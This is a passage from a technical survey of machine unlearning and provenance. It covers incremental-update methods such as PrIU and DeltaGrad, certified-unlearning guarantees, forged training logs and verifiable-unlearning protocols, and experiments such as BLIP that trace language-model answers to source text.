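where d is the fraction of records deleted and h is the width of an interval, here 0.00004. Compression adds a further small term. Since h is so small, d² dominates: it is 0.0001 when the operator deletes 1% of the records and 0.04 when the operator deletes 20%. These figures are to be multiplied by constants that depend on the data, so they are not error sizes in themselves, but they show that the guarantee is 400 times looser for the larger deletion. Exact deletion, of the kind in the two-record example, is available only for linear regression and only without the shortcuts.

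### Tests against retraining

Wu and colleagues tested PrIU on six datasets. They corrupted some of the training records by rescaling their values, trained a model on the mixture, deleted the corrupted records and compared PrIU's updated model with one retrained without them. The corrupted share ranged from 0.01% to 20%. The largest speed-ups came from small deletions:

| Data and model | Speed-up over retraining | Memory, as a multiple of retraining's |
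|---|---|---|
| Processor timings, linear regression | up to about 100 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Forest types (Covtype), logistic, batches of 10,000 | up to about 23 | 4 |
| Forest types (Covtype), logistic, batches of 200 | about 6 | 6 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), logistic | about 2.6 | 34 |
| News text (RCV1), logistic | about 1.1 | 1.1 |

PrIU saves the most time when batches are large and features are few, because it replaces work on each record with work on each feature. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 features per picture and ten categories, so a logistic regression applied directly to the pixels has about 30,000 weights. On that model, the speed-up was small and memory use was very high. The news data are sparse, meaning almost all entries are zero, because any one article contains few of the possible words. Retraining can skip the zeros, but compression would fill them in, so PrIU didn't use compression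 and the speed-up was only 10%.

These times exclude collecting the provenance, which happens during the original training. Excluding it is reasonable for someone who will make many deletions, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that for a single deletion the saving may be too small to justify the preparation. They also timed ten deletions in a row, each of about 0.1% of an enlarged dataset. PrIU-opt was about ten times as fast as retraining on one dataset, 4.6 times as fast on another and 3.2 times as fast on a third.

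Linear regression also has an older exact method, which uses sums similar to Cao and Yang's. The best weight in the two-record example is the total of xy divided by the total of x², or 7/5 = 1.4, which the two training steps had not yet reached. Subtracting the second record's share from both totals gives the best weight without it, 1/1 = 1. PrIU-opt's contribution to linear regression is speed, since it was faster than this method in all the linear tests. Logistic regression has no such pair of totals, so the older method doesn't work there, but PrIU does.

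### Comparison with influence functions

The main alternative was an influence function, which estimates the effect of removing a record from the finished model alone, without going back through the training steps. The standard method handles one record at a time. Wu and colleagues extended it to many and compared the results after deleting 20% of the records:

| Dataset | Accuracy, retraining and PrIU-opt | Accuracy, influence function | Similarity to retrained weights, PrIU-opt | Similarity to retrained weights, influence function |
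|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covtype, batches of 200 | 48.76% | 36.93% | 0.992 | 0.624 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 52.99% | 47.99% | 0.979 | −0.040 |
| Heartbeat | 82.78% | 74.34% | 1.00 | 0.143 |

A similarity of 1 means the two sets of weights point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The influence function was up to ten times as fast as PrIU-opt, but the weights it produced bore little resemblance to the retrained ones.

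The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The most common category makes up about 49% of the Covtype records, 53% of HIGGS and 83% of Heartbeat, so a model that always gave the most common answer would be as accurate as the retrained models. Two poor models can easily have the same accuracy. Comparing the models' weights is a more demanding test, which PrIU-opt passes.

The comparison also disadvantages influence functions, which assume that the change in the data is small. Removing a fifth of the records, all deliberately distorted, is a large change. The result is good evidence against using influence functions for bulk deletion, but little evidence about their accuracy for a single record. Wu and colleagues didn't run this baseline on the photographs or the news text because it requires a great deal of computation with so many features.

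### Why deep networks are different

Wu and colleagues hoped that PrIU would lead to similar methods for deep neural networks, but these networks lack the property that makes PrIU work. In linear regression, a record's matrix xᵢxᵢᵀ doesn't depend on the current weights, so PrIU can add up the matrices in advance and use the total with whatever weights a deletion produces. A deep network passes its input through many layers of weights, usually with a nonlinear function after each layer, so how a record changes one layer's weights depends on the current weights of the others. Any sum saved during the original training is therefore correct only for the weights at that moment.

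Replacing the curves with straight lines wouldn't solve this. The smallest two-layer network without curves predicts y as v × u × x. The update to u is proportional to vx(y − vux), which contains v twice and u once, so if u and v are formulas in the tokens, each update multiplies three formulas. After ten steps, a term can combine at most ten uses of records in linear regression, but up to 29,524 in this network, because this network's limit triples and increases by one at every step. Dropping the exponents reduces the number of distinct terms, but n records can still form 2ⁿ − 1 combinations.

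The error bounds don't carry over to deep networks either. They assume strong convexity, meaning that the error plotted against the weights forms a single bowl, so two training runs that start to differ are drawn back towards the same lowest point. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and a small difference early in training may grow.

Storage is a further problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a language model has 10 billion weights, that training takes 100,000 steps, and that each saved number takes 2 bytes. Saving one number per weight per step would need 2 petabytes, or 2 million gigabytes. At each step, PrIU saves two numbers per weight for each direction it keeps, so with 100 directions the total would be 400 petabytes. Storing the uncompressed matrices would be infeasible, since they would need 20 billion petabytes.

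General-purpose compression of provenance is unlikely to help much. Zhao and Krishnan (2024), in *Compression and In-Situ Query Processing for Fine-Grained Array Lineage*, describe cell-by-cell lineage as hard to store even for the smallest datasets. Their method greatly reduces the storage needed when the links follow a simple spatial pattern. The links in a trained network form a very simple pattern, because nearly every weight depends on nearly every record. Storing that pattern takes almost no space, but it is no use for deletion, which requires the size of each record's effect on each weight.

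### Replaying the training run

DeltaGrad gives up the tokens and keeps a diary of training instead. Wu, Dobriban and Davidson (2020), in *DeltaGrad*, save the weights at every step, together with the gradient (the slopes for all the weights). After a deletion, DeltaGrad repeats the training run from the beginning, but on most steps it estimates the gradient for the full data instead of calculating it:

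new gradient ≈ saved gradient + curvature × (new weights − saved weights)

DeltaGrad uses recent steps to estimate the curvature, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. It then calculates the deleted records' gradients exactly and subtracts them. It also computes the full gradient exactly during an initial period and at regular intervals afterward to stop errors from building up.

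For strongly convex models trained on all the data at once, DeltaGrad's error shrinks faster than the fraction of records deleted. Keeping the old model would give an error roughly proportional to that fraction, so DeltaGrad is provably better than doing nothing when deletions are small. With random batches of size B, the error bound has an extra term of order 1/B^(1/4). This factor is 0.1 for a batch of 10,000, so the guarantee is weak for batches of ordinary size.

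In tests on logistic regression with up to 1% of the records deleted, DeltaGrad was 1.6 to 6.5 times as fast as retraining. Its weights were within 0.0001 of the retrained ones, at most a tenth of the distance between the original and retrained weights. Its largest speedup was on the RCV1 news text, where PrIU had been barely faster than retraining, although the two tests used very different batch sizes.

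DeltaGrad was also tested on a small neural network, with two layers and 300 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. The speed-up fell to about 1.4 times. With 1% of the training data deleted, accuracy was 92.370%, against 92.373% for retraining. But DeltaGrad's theory does not cover this network, and the method had to calculate the gradient exactly for the first quarter of the steps and at least every other step after that. For a larger image network, the researchers froze all the layers except the last, which makes the problem close to logistic regression.

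For the illustrative language model, DeltaGrad's stored training history would take up 4 petabytes, a hundredth of PrIU's total. A large company could store that. Time is the harder problem, because the replay still has to go through all 100,000 steps, and a speed-up of 1.4 would save less than a third of the time needed for retraining.

### Exact provenance up to the model

Most machine learning projects prepare their data before training by joining tables, filtering rows and converting text or categories into numbers. These steps resemble database queries, and provenance polynomials work well on them. *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, 2022) presents Datascope, a system that tracks provenance exactly through the preparation and then replaces the real model with a simpler one.

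If data preparation converts each record into one training example, the example's label is that record's token. If it makes several copies of a picture by rotating it, each copy is labeled with the original picture's token. If it joins an email to a record about the sender, the resulting example's label is the product of their tokens.

The stand-in is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new item the label most common among the training examples most similar to it. The simplest version uses only the closest example. Example t then determines the answer exactly when t is present and every closer example is absent. This condition is a short logical formula in the tokens. It isn't monotone, because deleting one example can make another determine the answer.

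Datascope uses these formulas to calculate Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. A record's Shapley value is the average change it makes to a model's accuracy or fairness when it joins a group of other records, counting every group size equally. The same calculation can divide the weight in the two-record regression. The first record adds 0.19 when it comes first and 0.09 when it comes second, so its share is 0.14. The second record's share is 0.91. The shares add up to 1.05 because each record takes half of the joint term.

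For most models, the calculation would require retraining on an exponential number of groups. It takes little more time than sorting the records when the simplest nearest-neighbour model stands in for the real one and data preparation is one-to-one. Karlaš and colleagues report that Datascope was up to 10,000 times as fast as methods that retrain the real model on random samples of groups, and usually at least as good at finding records worth repairing.

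Rescaling incomes by their average is a common kind of preparation, but it doesn't fit the scheme because it makes every training example depend on every record. Datascope calculates the average once, from all the data, and then treats it as fixed. With that simplification, it could handle the vast majority of some 500,000 Microsoft pipelines that Karlaš and colleagues examined.

This trade-off is sensible for debugging, where the aim is to decide which records to inspect first, but poor for revocation. A deleted person's income would still be part of the average, and the scores measure the record's effect on the stand-in, which may differ from its effect on the real model. Karlaš and colleagues expect the stand-in to fail when a model relies on global properties of the data, such as the balance between populations, so they fall back on the slower sampling methods in those cases.

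### Provenance of a model's answers

Provenance tracking can also start after training. Zhang, Zhou and Ujcich (2024), in *Provenance-Enabled Explainable AI*, record a single run of a trained model as a graph of the input features, the weights, every intermediate number and the operations that connect them. Tracing backwards from an output finds everything that went into it, and tracing forwards from an input finds everything the input affected.

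The purpose is to explain answers with less computation. A standard method changes one input feature at a time and reruns the model to see how the answer changes. Zhang and colleagues estimated that this would take over 30 hours for a text-classification task with more than 50,000 input features. With the graph, software can recalculate only the parts that a change affects and skip those where the effect is negligible. In their case studies, this reduced computation by a factor of up to 100,000.

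In these graphs the weights are starting points, with no record of how they were produced. If an assistant used its parametric knowledge to say who employs Dana Reyes, a backward trace from the answer would end at the question and a very large number of weights. Tracing those weights back to the staff newsletter would require a record of training, which PrIU can supply only for regression models.

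## What can be proved about deleting data from a trained model

Nobody has a practical way to record how each training example affected each weight in a deep network. After deleting data, a developer may still be able to prove that training without that data could equally well have produced the new model. This claim is about the deletion method as a whole, so proving it doesn't require tracing individual weights.

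### Exact and approximate unlearning

Let D be the training data, S the records to delete, D∖S the data that remain, A the training method and U(D, S) the model that an unlearning method makes from the trained one. Unlearning is exact if it meets the retraining standard with no gap. For every set of models E, unlearning and retraining must then be equally likely to produce a member of E:

P[U(D, S) ∈ E] = P[A(D∖S) ∈ E].

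*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) defines exact unlearning as the equality of two probability distributions, one over the models that unlearning can produce and the other over the models that retraining without the deleted data can produce. For example, exact unlearning must be as likely as retraining to produce a model that names Harlow Foods when someone asks where Dana Reyes works, and the same goes for every other behaviour.

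Approximate unlearning allows a gap, which two small numbers ε and δ limit:

P[U(D, S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D∖S) ∈ E] + δ,

and the same with U(D, S) and A(D∖S) exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, a behaviour that appears in 10% of retrained models must appear in between 9.0% and 11.2% of unlearned ones. With ε = 5, it could be up to 148 times as likely as after retraining, so the guarantee would mean almost nothing. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, warn that companies may advertise such guarantees without mentioning that their numbers are this weak.

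### Which models have guarantees

| Method | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Update the few sums from which the model is computed | Exact | The model depends on its data only through those sums |
| Train separate models on random parts of the data and retrain only the affected ones | Exact, for any type of model | Requests don't depend on what the models have revealed |
| Find nearly the best weights for the remaining data, then add noise | Approximate | The error forms a single bowl (strong convexity) |
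| Train a network on permanent data, then fit a convex model on top with users' data | Approximate | Nobody will ever withdraw the permanent data |
| Add noise at every training step | Approximate | The error is smooth and, if it doesn't form a bowl, has an upper limit |

When a model's training loss is bowl-shaped, removing one record from a large dataset moves the lowest point only slightly. An operator can therefore bring the weights close to the new lowest point and hide the remaining difference by adding a small amount of random noise to them.

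Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, analyse the last method in the table. To delete records, the operator continues noisy training from the current weights, using only the remaining data. For convex models with a penalty on large weights, the number of steps that guarantees deletion is

K ≥ 4κ · ln(ε₁/ε₂).

Here κ is the ratio of the bowl's steepest curvature to its shallowest, ε₁ limits what the model reveals about records still present, and ε₂ sets a stricter limit for deleted ones. Both limits use Rényi divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. With κ = 10, ε₁ = 1, ε₂ = 0.01 and divergence of order 2, deleting one record takes 185 steps, while training a model with 100 weights on a million records takes about 840 under the same theorem. Deleting many records at once may take extra steps to restore accuracy.

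Their theorem for models without a bowl-shaped error doesn't cover ordinary language-model training, because the usual training error has no upper limit. That error is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next word. Work on the problem continues, and *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) cites three papers from 2025 on certified unlearning for neural networks or other non-convex problems.

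### Requests that depend on what the model revealed

Many of these proofs assume that people decide what to delete without looking at the model's outputs. That is unrealistic, since the outputs may be the reason someone asks for deletion. Gupta and colleagues point out that researchers might publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, and that those people might then all ask for their data to be deleted.

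Their counterexample uses a dataset with two copies of every record. The operator splits the data at random into three parts and trains a model on each. Every model is a lookup table that returns the correct label for a record in its part and a blank for any other. The system returns the majority answer. If the two copies of a record are in different parts, two models return the correct label, so the system does too. If both copies are in the same part, two models return a blank, so the system returns a blank. The chance that the copies are in different parts is 2/3, so the system labels about two-thirds of the records correctly.

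Now suppose that everyone whose record the system labels correctly asks for deletion. The operator removes those records and retrains each part that contained them. Every remaining pair has both copies in one part, so accuracy falls to zero. Full retraining would split the data at random again and bring accuracy back to about two-thirds. The deletion method is exact when people choose their requests in advance, but when requests depend on the system's labels, as they do here, it gives a completely different result from full retraining.

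Gupta and colleagues also showed the problem in image classifiers trained on three standard datasets. They used the models' confidence to guess which part each picture belonged to, then deleted pictures from the targeted parts. The resulting models differed measurably from what retraining would give. Methods that use no randomness, or only fresh randomness after each request, don't have this weakness.

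As a remedy, they propose differential privacy, which limits how much any one input can change the probabilities of the outputs. They apply it to the random choices made in training, so that published answers reveal little about how the operator split the data. Adding modest noise stopped their attack on the image classifiers, but they acknowledge that the proven bounds are too weak to be useful in most realistic settings.

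Chourasia and Shah found a deeper problem, which affects even full retraining. In their example, the "model" is just the total of the numbers in the data. If the total is negative, everyone with a negative number leaves; otherwise, everyone else leaves. An observer sees only the total published afterwards. The last column below adds the case in which the record in question never existed:

| | Record is −1 | Record is 1 | No such record |
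|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data | −2, −1, 2 | −2, 1, 2 | −2, 2 |
| First total | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data left after the requests | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Total after exact deletion | 2 | −2 | −2 |

An observer who knows the rule and sees a total of 2 can conclude that the deleted record was −1. The operator has met the retraining standard, but the record affected who else left, and that effect remains. If the record had never existed, the final total would have been −2. So retraining on the remaining data is not always the same as never having had the record.

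Chourasia and Shah prove that preventing this leak requires protecting the privacy of the records that remain. Under their guarantee, the limit for deleted records rises by ε₁ with each published model that influences later requests. With ε₁ = 1 and ten such models, the limit rises from 0.01 to 10.01, so a useful guarantee requires a much smaller ε₁ or very few releases.

### Information left in internal state

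If a system has a private memory, its deletion method can also fail when people choose their requests in advance. For example, PrIU and DeltaGrad save material during training. If the operator doesn't correct this material after a deletion, it still contains the deleted record's influence and can pass that influence on to later models.

Chourasia and Shah's counterexample is a service that publishes how many of its records have some property, with random noise added. It also secretly counts the deleted records that had the property, divides this count by the number of updates so far, and adds the result to each release. The added amount is never more than 1, so the noise hides it well enough that each release, taken alone, satisfies the definition of approximate unlearning. But each release after a deletion contains a little information about the deleted record, and Chourasia and Shah conclude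 that someone who sees enough releases can identify that record.

Their formula doesn't quite support that conclusion, because one record's share of the added amount shrinks with every update, too quickly for averaging to separate it from the noise with certainty. The example works if the service instead adds 1 to every release when one particular deleted record had the property, and the other records stay the same. With ε = 0.1, the noise in one release has a standard deviation of about 14, which hides the extra 1. Averaging 10,000 releases reduces the standard deviation to about 0.14, so the extra 1 is obvious.

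Chourasia and Shah require a deletion method to keep no hidden state that depends on deleted records. This rules out some of the fastest methods, unless the operator can remove the records' influence from that state as thoroughly as from the model.

### Forged training logs

A company may publish new weights and say it has unlearned a record. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can confirm this from the weights, because training with and without the record can produce nearly the same weights.

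The one-weight model from the regression example shows how. Training on the record x = 2, y = 3 alone took the weight from 0 to 0.6 and then to 0.96. Each step raises the weight w by 0.1 × x(y − wx). The record (1, 6) would also have raised it from 0 to 0.6, and (1, 4.2) would then have raised it from 0.6 to 0.96. The owner can keep the same weights and present a log that lists these two records instead of (2, 3), and every calculation in the log will be correct.

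Large models train on batches of records, which makes substitution easier. Each update uses the average gradient of a batch, and averages over large random batches tend to be similar. If σ² is the variance of a single record's update, the chance that a batch of b records gives an update more than t away from the overall average is at most σ²/(bt²). A batch 100 times as large makes this bound 100 times as small. Thudi and colleagues use this bound to prove that an owner who can choose the batch size and collect unlimited data can forge a log to within any error above zero.

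They also built an attack on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For a training step that used the unwanted record, the attack drew many random batches without it and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the resulting weights differed from the logged ones by about 0.000001. When the attack had only 1,000 records to draw from, the difference was still below 0.0001.

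Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a company can make is about the process it used. The formal definitions are still useful because they describe the range of models a method produces, and someone can prove that a method meets them. But inspecting one finished model can't show that the company ran that method.

### How hard forging is in practice

Later researchers dispute how easily an owner could deceive a careful auditor. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that Baluta and colleagues proved that existing attacks cannot reproduce the logged weights exactly. An auditor with the original software, hardware and random seeds could therefore reject any log with a nonzero error. An auditor without the same equipment would find small errors even in genuine logs, because computers round numbers and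 may add them in a different order.

Suliman and colleagues measured these honest errors on four small models and compared them with the errors from forging. When an attack had to replace a whole batch, its error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error at standard precision and about 100 times at the lowest precision they tested. Replacing one record in a large batch was sometimes much harder to detect. At the lowest precision, with one record replaced in a batch of 100, the forging error was at most about ten times the honest error and sometimes no larger.

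The auditor also has to know how much error to expect without forgery. For the digit-recognition network, this error was about 0.00000001 on the same type of graphics card but up to 0.000001 on a different one. The larger error is as large as that in Thudi and colleagues' best forgeries, so an auditor who allows for different hardware might accept some of them.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that very few data points can imitate a given record's gradient. Under their assumptions, the volume of such points shrinks at least as fast as t^((d−r)/2), where t is the permitted error, d is the number of features and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r = 10, reducing the permitted error tenfold reduces this bound by a factor of 100,000. This favours the auditor, because an owner who invents substitute records would usually need strange ones, which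 statistical tests could detect.

These replies make a detailed training log much better evidence than Thudi and colleagues suggested, but they don't make the weights alone any more informative. The tests require the log, the intermediate weights and the data in each batch. They also offer little protection when the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted record, because the near-copy is an ordinary record that produces almost the same update.

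### How a verifiable-unlearning protocol works

Few companies would give an auditor their full training log. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography instead. Its protocol relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The protocol also uses succinct proofs, which let a verifier check that a computation was correct without repeating it.

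1. **Agree on the method.** The company and its users fix the training procedure, the unlearning procedure and their settings, including any random seed.
2. **Commit to the data and model.** The company gives each record a unique identifier and publishes hashes of the model, the training state, the list of training records and the list of deleted records. It can't later substitute different contents without changing the hashes.
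3. **Prove the training.** The company proves that the agreed procedure, applied to the committed records, produced the committed model. The proof also covers the absence of every deleted record from the newly added data.
4. **Prove the update.** When a user asks for deletion, the company moves the record's hash from the training list to the deleted list, runs the unlearning procedure and proves that it did both correctly.
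5. **Prove the absence.** The company gives the user a short chain of hashes showing that the record is on the deleted list. Since the earlier proofs show that the two lists never overlap, the record can't be in the training list.

The list of deleted records can only grow, so the company can't quietly put a deleted record back in a later update. To be sure of this, users have to check every update or trust an auditor to do it.

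### What the proof leaves out

The protocol recognises a record by its identifier and exact contents. If the company adds the same data again under another user's identifier, the hash is different and all the proofs still pass. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem aside, since another user might honestly have the same data. A paraphrase also has a different hash, so it would pass too, as would the conference programme in the Reyes example.

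The proof also shows only that the company ran the agreed procedure, not that the procedure works. One of the three procedures that Eisenhofer and colleagues tested only subtracts the deleted record's own updates from the final weights, so the record's indirect effects remain even if the proof is valid. The protocol doesn't establish which model answers users' questions either, so the company would need a separate proof that it had deployed the model it committed to.

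Forging remains possible if the company can choose its batches. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, point out that a company could retrain on an approved dataset but choose batches whose updates closely imitate the deleted record's. Each calculation would be correct, so the proof would pass. They propose selecting the batches with a random function whose output anyone can verify and the company can't control. Random selection doesn't help with near-copies of the deleted record, which have the same effect in any batch. *zkUnlearner* therefore also requires a proof that compares each record's update with the deleted record's and flags close matches, but someone still has to decide how to handle those matches.

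### The cost of proving training

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested their protocol on very small models. For a linear regression with 100 records, proving the training took about four and a half minutes, and proving the deletion of ten records by retraining took about five. Proving deletion by subtracting the records' updates, which gives a weaker guarantee, took only 2 minutes 18 seconds.

Proofs for larger models have improved mainly by covering less of the computation. Kaizen, a system from 2024, proves individual training steps of an image classifier. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves training steps that change only a small set of a language model's weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well the finished model predicts text chosen by an auditor, without proving any of the training steps.

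| Year | Subject of the proof | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A complete training run on 100 records | Network with four hidden neurons | 24 minutes |
| 2024 | One training step | VGG-11 image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| 2025 | One step of limited fine-tuning | Language model | 17–31 seconds |
| 2026 | The finished model's score on chosen text | Language model with 13 billion weights | 131 seconds, for the main operations |

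At 15 minutes per step, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years, even for a network as small as VGG-11. Limited fine-tuning is feasible to prove. At 17 seconds per step, 10,000 steps would take about two days, and checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second. But that proof starts from an existing language model, so it can't show which data went into that model's original training.

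Trusted hardware is an alternative to these cryptographic proofs. A protected part of a processor runs the training program and signs a statement identifying it. This avoids constructing a mathematical proof, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier unlearning system built this way also failed to prevent forged batches.

The 2026 method is the only one in the table that handles a model with billions of weights in minutes, but it doesn't prove deletion. Liang and colleagues make the company commit to its weights before the auditor chooses the text, so the company can't adjust the model to the test. The auditor could submit the newsletter about Reyes and learn how well the model predicts it. An unusually good prediction would suggest that the model had memorised the newsletter, but a poor one wouldn't show that the newsletter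 was absent from training.

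## Experiments on tracing answers to retrieved documents

When an AI system answers from retrieved documents, an operator can test where the answer came from by removing or altering a document, asking the question again and seeing whether the answer changes. The test takes seconds and requires no record of training. Database software can calculate provenance while it runs a query, but a language model produces no reliable account of how it used its documents, so researchers have to infer provenance from such experiments.

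### Finding text that reproduces an answer

Journalists and researchers in California are building a statewide database of police use of force from more than 1.5 million pages of records. A language model can extract the officers' names from a 35-page file, but the journalists often reread the file to check them. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, who collaborate on the project, wanted to show the reader only the part of the file that matters for the answer. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) defines provenance as a part of the text from which the same model gives the same answer, or an equivalent one. This is a witness in the database sense, with sentences in place of records. A language model judges whether two answers are equivalent, and such judges were right about 94% of the time on a standard set of sentence pairs.

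The obvious ways to pick out this text often fail. Lin and colleagues took 500 questions, each with a document, from each of five collections. They selected text that seemed relevant and asked the question again with only that text:

| How the text was selected | Answer reproduced, average | Range across collections |
|---|---|---|
| Search, best-matching 1% of the document | 16% | 9–23% |
| Search, best-matching 5% | 37% | 24–46% |
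| Search, best-matching 10% | 63% | 49–78% |
| Gemini 2 Flash, asked to list the sentences | 52% | 37–68% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to list the sentences | 65% | 59–71% |
| GPT-4o, asked to list the sentences | 74% | 65–79% |

Their own system, BLIP, searches for a sufficient text by trial and error:

1. **Rank.** BLIP divides the document into 20 equal blocks and ranks them by how closely they match the question and answer.
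2. **Prune.** It asks the question with the top block alone, then with the top two, and so on until the original answer returns. If about eight blocks are not enough, it switches to a binary search over the ranking, which needs fewer attempts.
3. **Refine.** It deletes a sentence from the end of the remaining text and asks again. If the answer is unchanged, it next tries deleting two sentences, then four. If the answer changes, it restores the sentences and goes back to trying one. It makes repeated passes until a whole pass removes nothing. For texts of fewer than ten sentences, the researchers recommend always deleting one sentence at a time, which costs less.

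The result made up 3% to 11% of the document, and finding it cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question. Deleting one sentence at a time from the full document cost over 100 times as much on a collection of scientific papers.

BLIP checks that the text it returns reproduces the answer, so its perfect score on that measure is guaranteed. A more informative test used 200 questions about tables, for which the researchers knew which rows contained the answer. BLIP returned exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of the questions, depending on the table and the difficulty. Models asked to name the rows got them exactly right 58% to 83% of the time.

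### Sufficient text and deletion

Text can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary for it. In the Reyes case, BLIP would return a sentence from one of the three documents that name her employer, but deleting that document would not change the answer. An extended version of BLIP looks for several sufficient texts by repeatedly splitting the document in half, but it isn't guaranteed to find them all. Predicting how a deletion will affect an answer requires every minimal witness, even for a simple database query.

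A sufficient text can also produce the right answer for the wrong reason. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about when a scientific paper was published. The model may find the same year in an entry for another paper in the reference list. A model that learned the answer in training may also give that answer whatever text it receives, and BLIP's test cannot distinguish this from an answer taken from the text.

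Averages cause a different failure. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, and so is the average of 3 alone, so BLIP could return the single number 3 as the provenance. Anyone relying on that would expect the average to stay at 3 after 5 is deleted, but it would fall to 2.5.

Negation is a problem because the answer depends on something being absent from the text. If the question asks which officers a report mentions at most three times, BLIP might return one mention of each. That is enough to reproduce the list, but it doesn't show that the report has no fourth mention of any listed officer. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend their provenance for questions that resemble positive database queries, and for counts and sums that can only grow as the text grows.

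### Are language models monotone?

For a positive query, an answer survives any deletion that leaves one of its witnesses intact. Lin and colleagues tested whether language models behave this way on three of the collections. For each question, they started with the text BLIP had found, added randomly chosen sentences from the rest of the document, and checked whether the model still gave the original answer. Each trial amounts to deleting part of the document while keeping a sufficient text.

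They also tested a weaker property, weak monotonicity. A task is weakly monotone if, starting from any sufficient text, the rest of the document can be restored one sentence at a time, in some order, without ever losing the answer.

| Model | Random selections that kept the answer | Tasks that passed the weaker test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.7% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 88.0% | 96.7% |

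So 6% to 12% of these deletions changed the answer even though they left the sufficient text intact. Some of the changes may be mistakes by the judging model. Random variation explains few of them, since 50 repeats of the same question gave equivalent answers at least 97% of the time on average. Extra sentences can distract a model or change how it reads the relevant ones, a problem that database queries don't have. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

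The figures in the middle column are average success rates across trials, although Lin and colleagues describe them as percentages of strongly monotone tasks, meaning tasks in which adding text never loses the answer. If every task failed in one trial out of ten, the average would be 90% and no task would be strongly monotone. The true share of such tasks can't be higher than these averages and may be much lower. The weaker test can pass tasks that don't meet its definition, because it starts from only one sufficient text per task when the definition covers all of them. It can also fail tasks that do meet the definition, because it counts a task as a failure after 500 unsuccessful queries.

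### A gap in the proof of minimality

BLIP stops when deleting any single remaining sentence would change the answer. Lin and colleagues call the result minimal, but in database theory a result is minimal only if no smaller part of it, of any size, is enough to produce the answer. Their Theorem 1 states that the two properties are equivalent whenever a task is weakly monotone. Nearly all the tasks passed the test for weak monotonicity, so by the theorem BLIP's results would meet the stricter definition on nearly all of them.

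The proof is by contradiction. If BLIP's text P contained a smaller sufficient text P′, weak monotonicity would supposedly let P′ grow into P one sentence at a time, remaining sufficient at each step. The text just before P would then be P with one sentence missing, but BLIP stopped because no single sentence could be removed from P without making it insufficient. The flaw is that weak monotonicity guarantees a path from P′ to the full document, which may not pass through P.

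A document with four sentences, a, b, c and d, shows that the theorem is false. Suppose that these texts, and no others, produce the answer:

{a}, {a, d}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, c} and {a, b, c, d}.

The task is weakly monotone. Starting from {a}, we can add d, then b, then c without losing the answer, and every other sufficient text can also be extended to the full document one sentence at a time without losing it. If BLIP starts from the full document and uses its one-at-a-time method for short texts, it deletes d and then stops at {a, b, c}, because removing any one sentence leaves {b, c}, {a, c} or {a, b}, none of which is sufficient. Yet {a} alone is sufficient. The method for longer texts would find {a}, because after deleting d it would try deleting b and c together. The full system might also find {a} if its ranking put that sentence first.

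Assuming strong monotonicity makes the theorem correct. If P contains a smaller sufficient text P′, then removing any sentence that is in P but not in P′ leaves a text that still contains P′. By strong monotonicity, that text is also sufficient, so BLIP could not have stopped at P.

The error matters little to a journalist checking a name, because BLIP's text still reproduces the answer, though it may be longer than necessary. Deletion is a bigger problem. In the same example, deleting b from the full document removes the answer, and then deleting c as well restores it.

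### Citations that support and citations that cause

Many AI systems show citations beside their answers. A citation may mean that a passage supports the statement, or that the passage caused the model to make it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution. A passage that the model misreads can cause a statement it does not support. When a model answers from its weights and then cites a passage that happens to agree, the passage supports the statement but did not cause it.

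Training can improve supportive citations considerably. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights to follow each sentence of its answer with the source sentences that support it, each labelled as quotation, compression or inference. They built the training data from GPT-4o's annotations, which people then checked. They first trained the model by imitation, then rewarded it for resembling the reference answer and for listing the same sources and labels.

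The trained model scored 51 out of 100 for matching the reference sources and labels, against 45 for the best of 14 other models and 18 for GPT-5. Another model graded the citations out of 5 and gave 4.43 for quotation, 2.45 for compression and 1.40 for inference, which means drawing a conclusion from several sentences. Part of the gap between these three scores may come from the grading, which penalises an answer for lacking a type of label that the reference contains, but readers also need the most help with inference.

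This training rewards the model for listing the same source sentences as the reference, whether or not deleting them would change what it writes. A high score is good evidence that a reader will find support at the cited place, but it is no evidence that the model would stop making the statement if the cited document were withdrawn.

### Changing a fact and asking again

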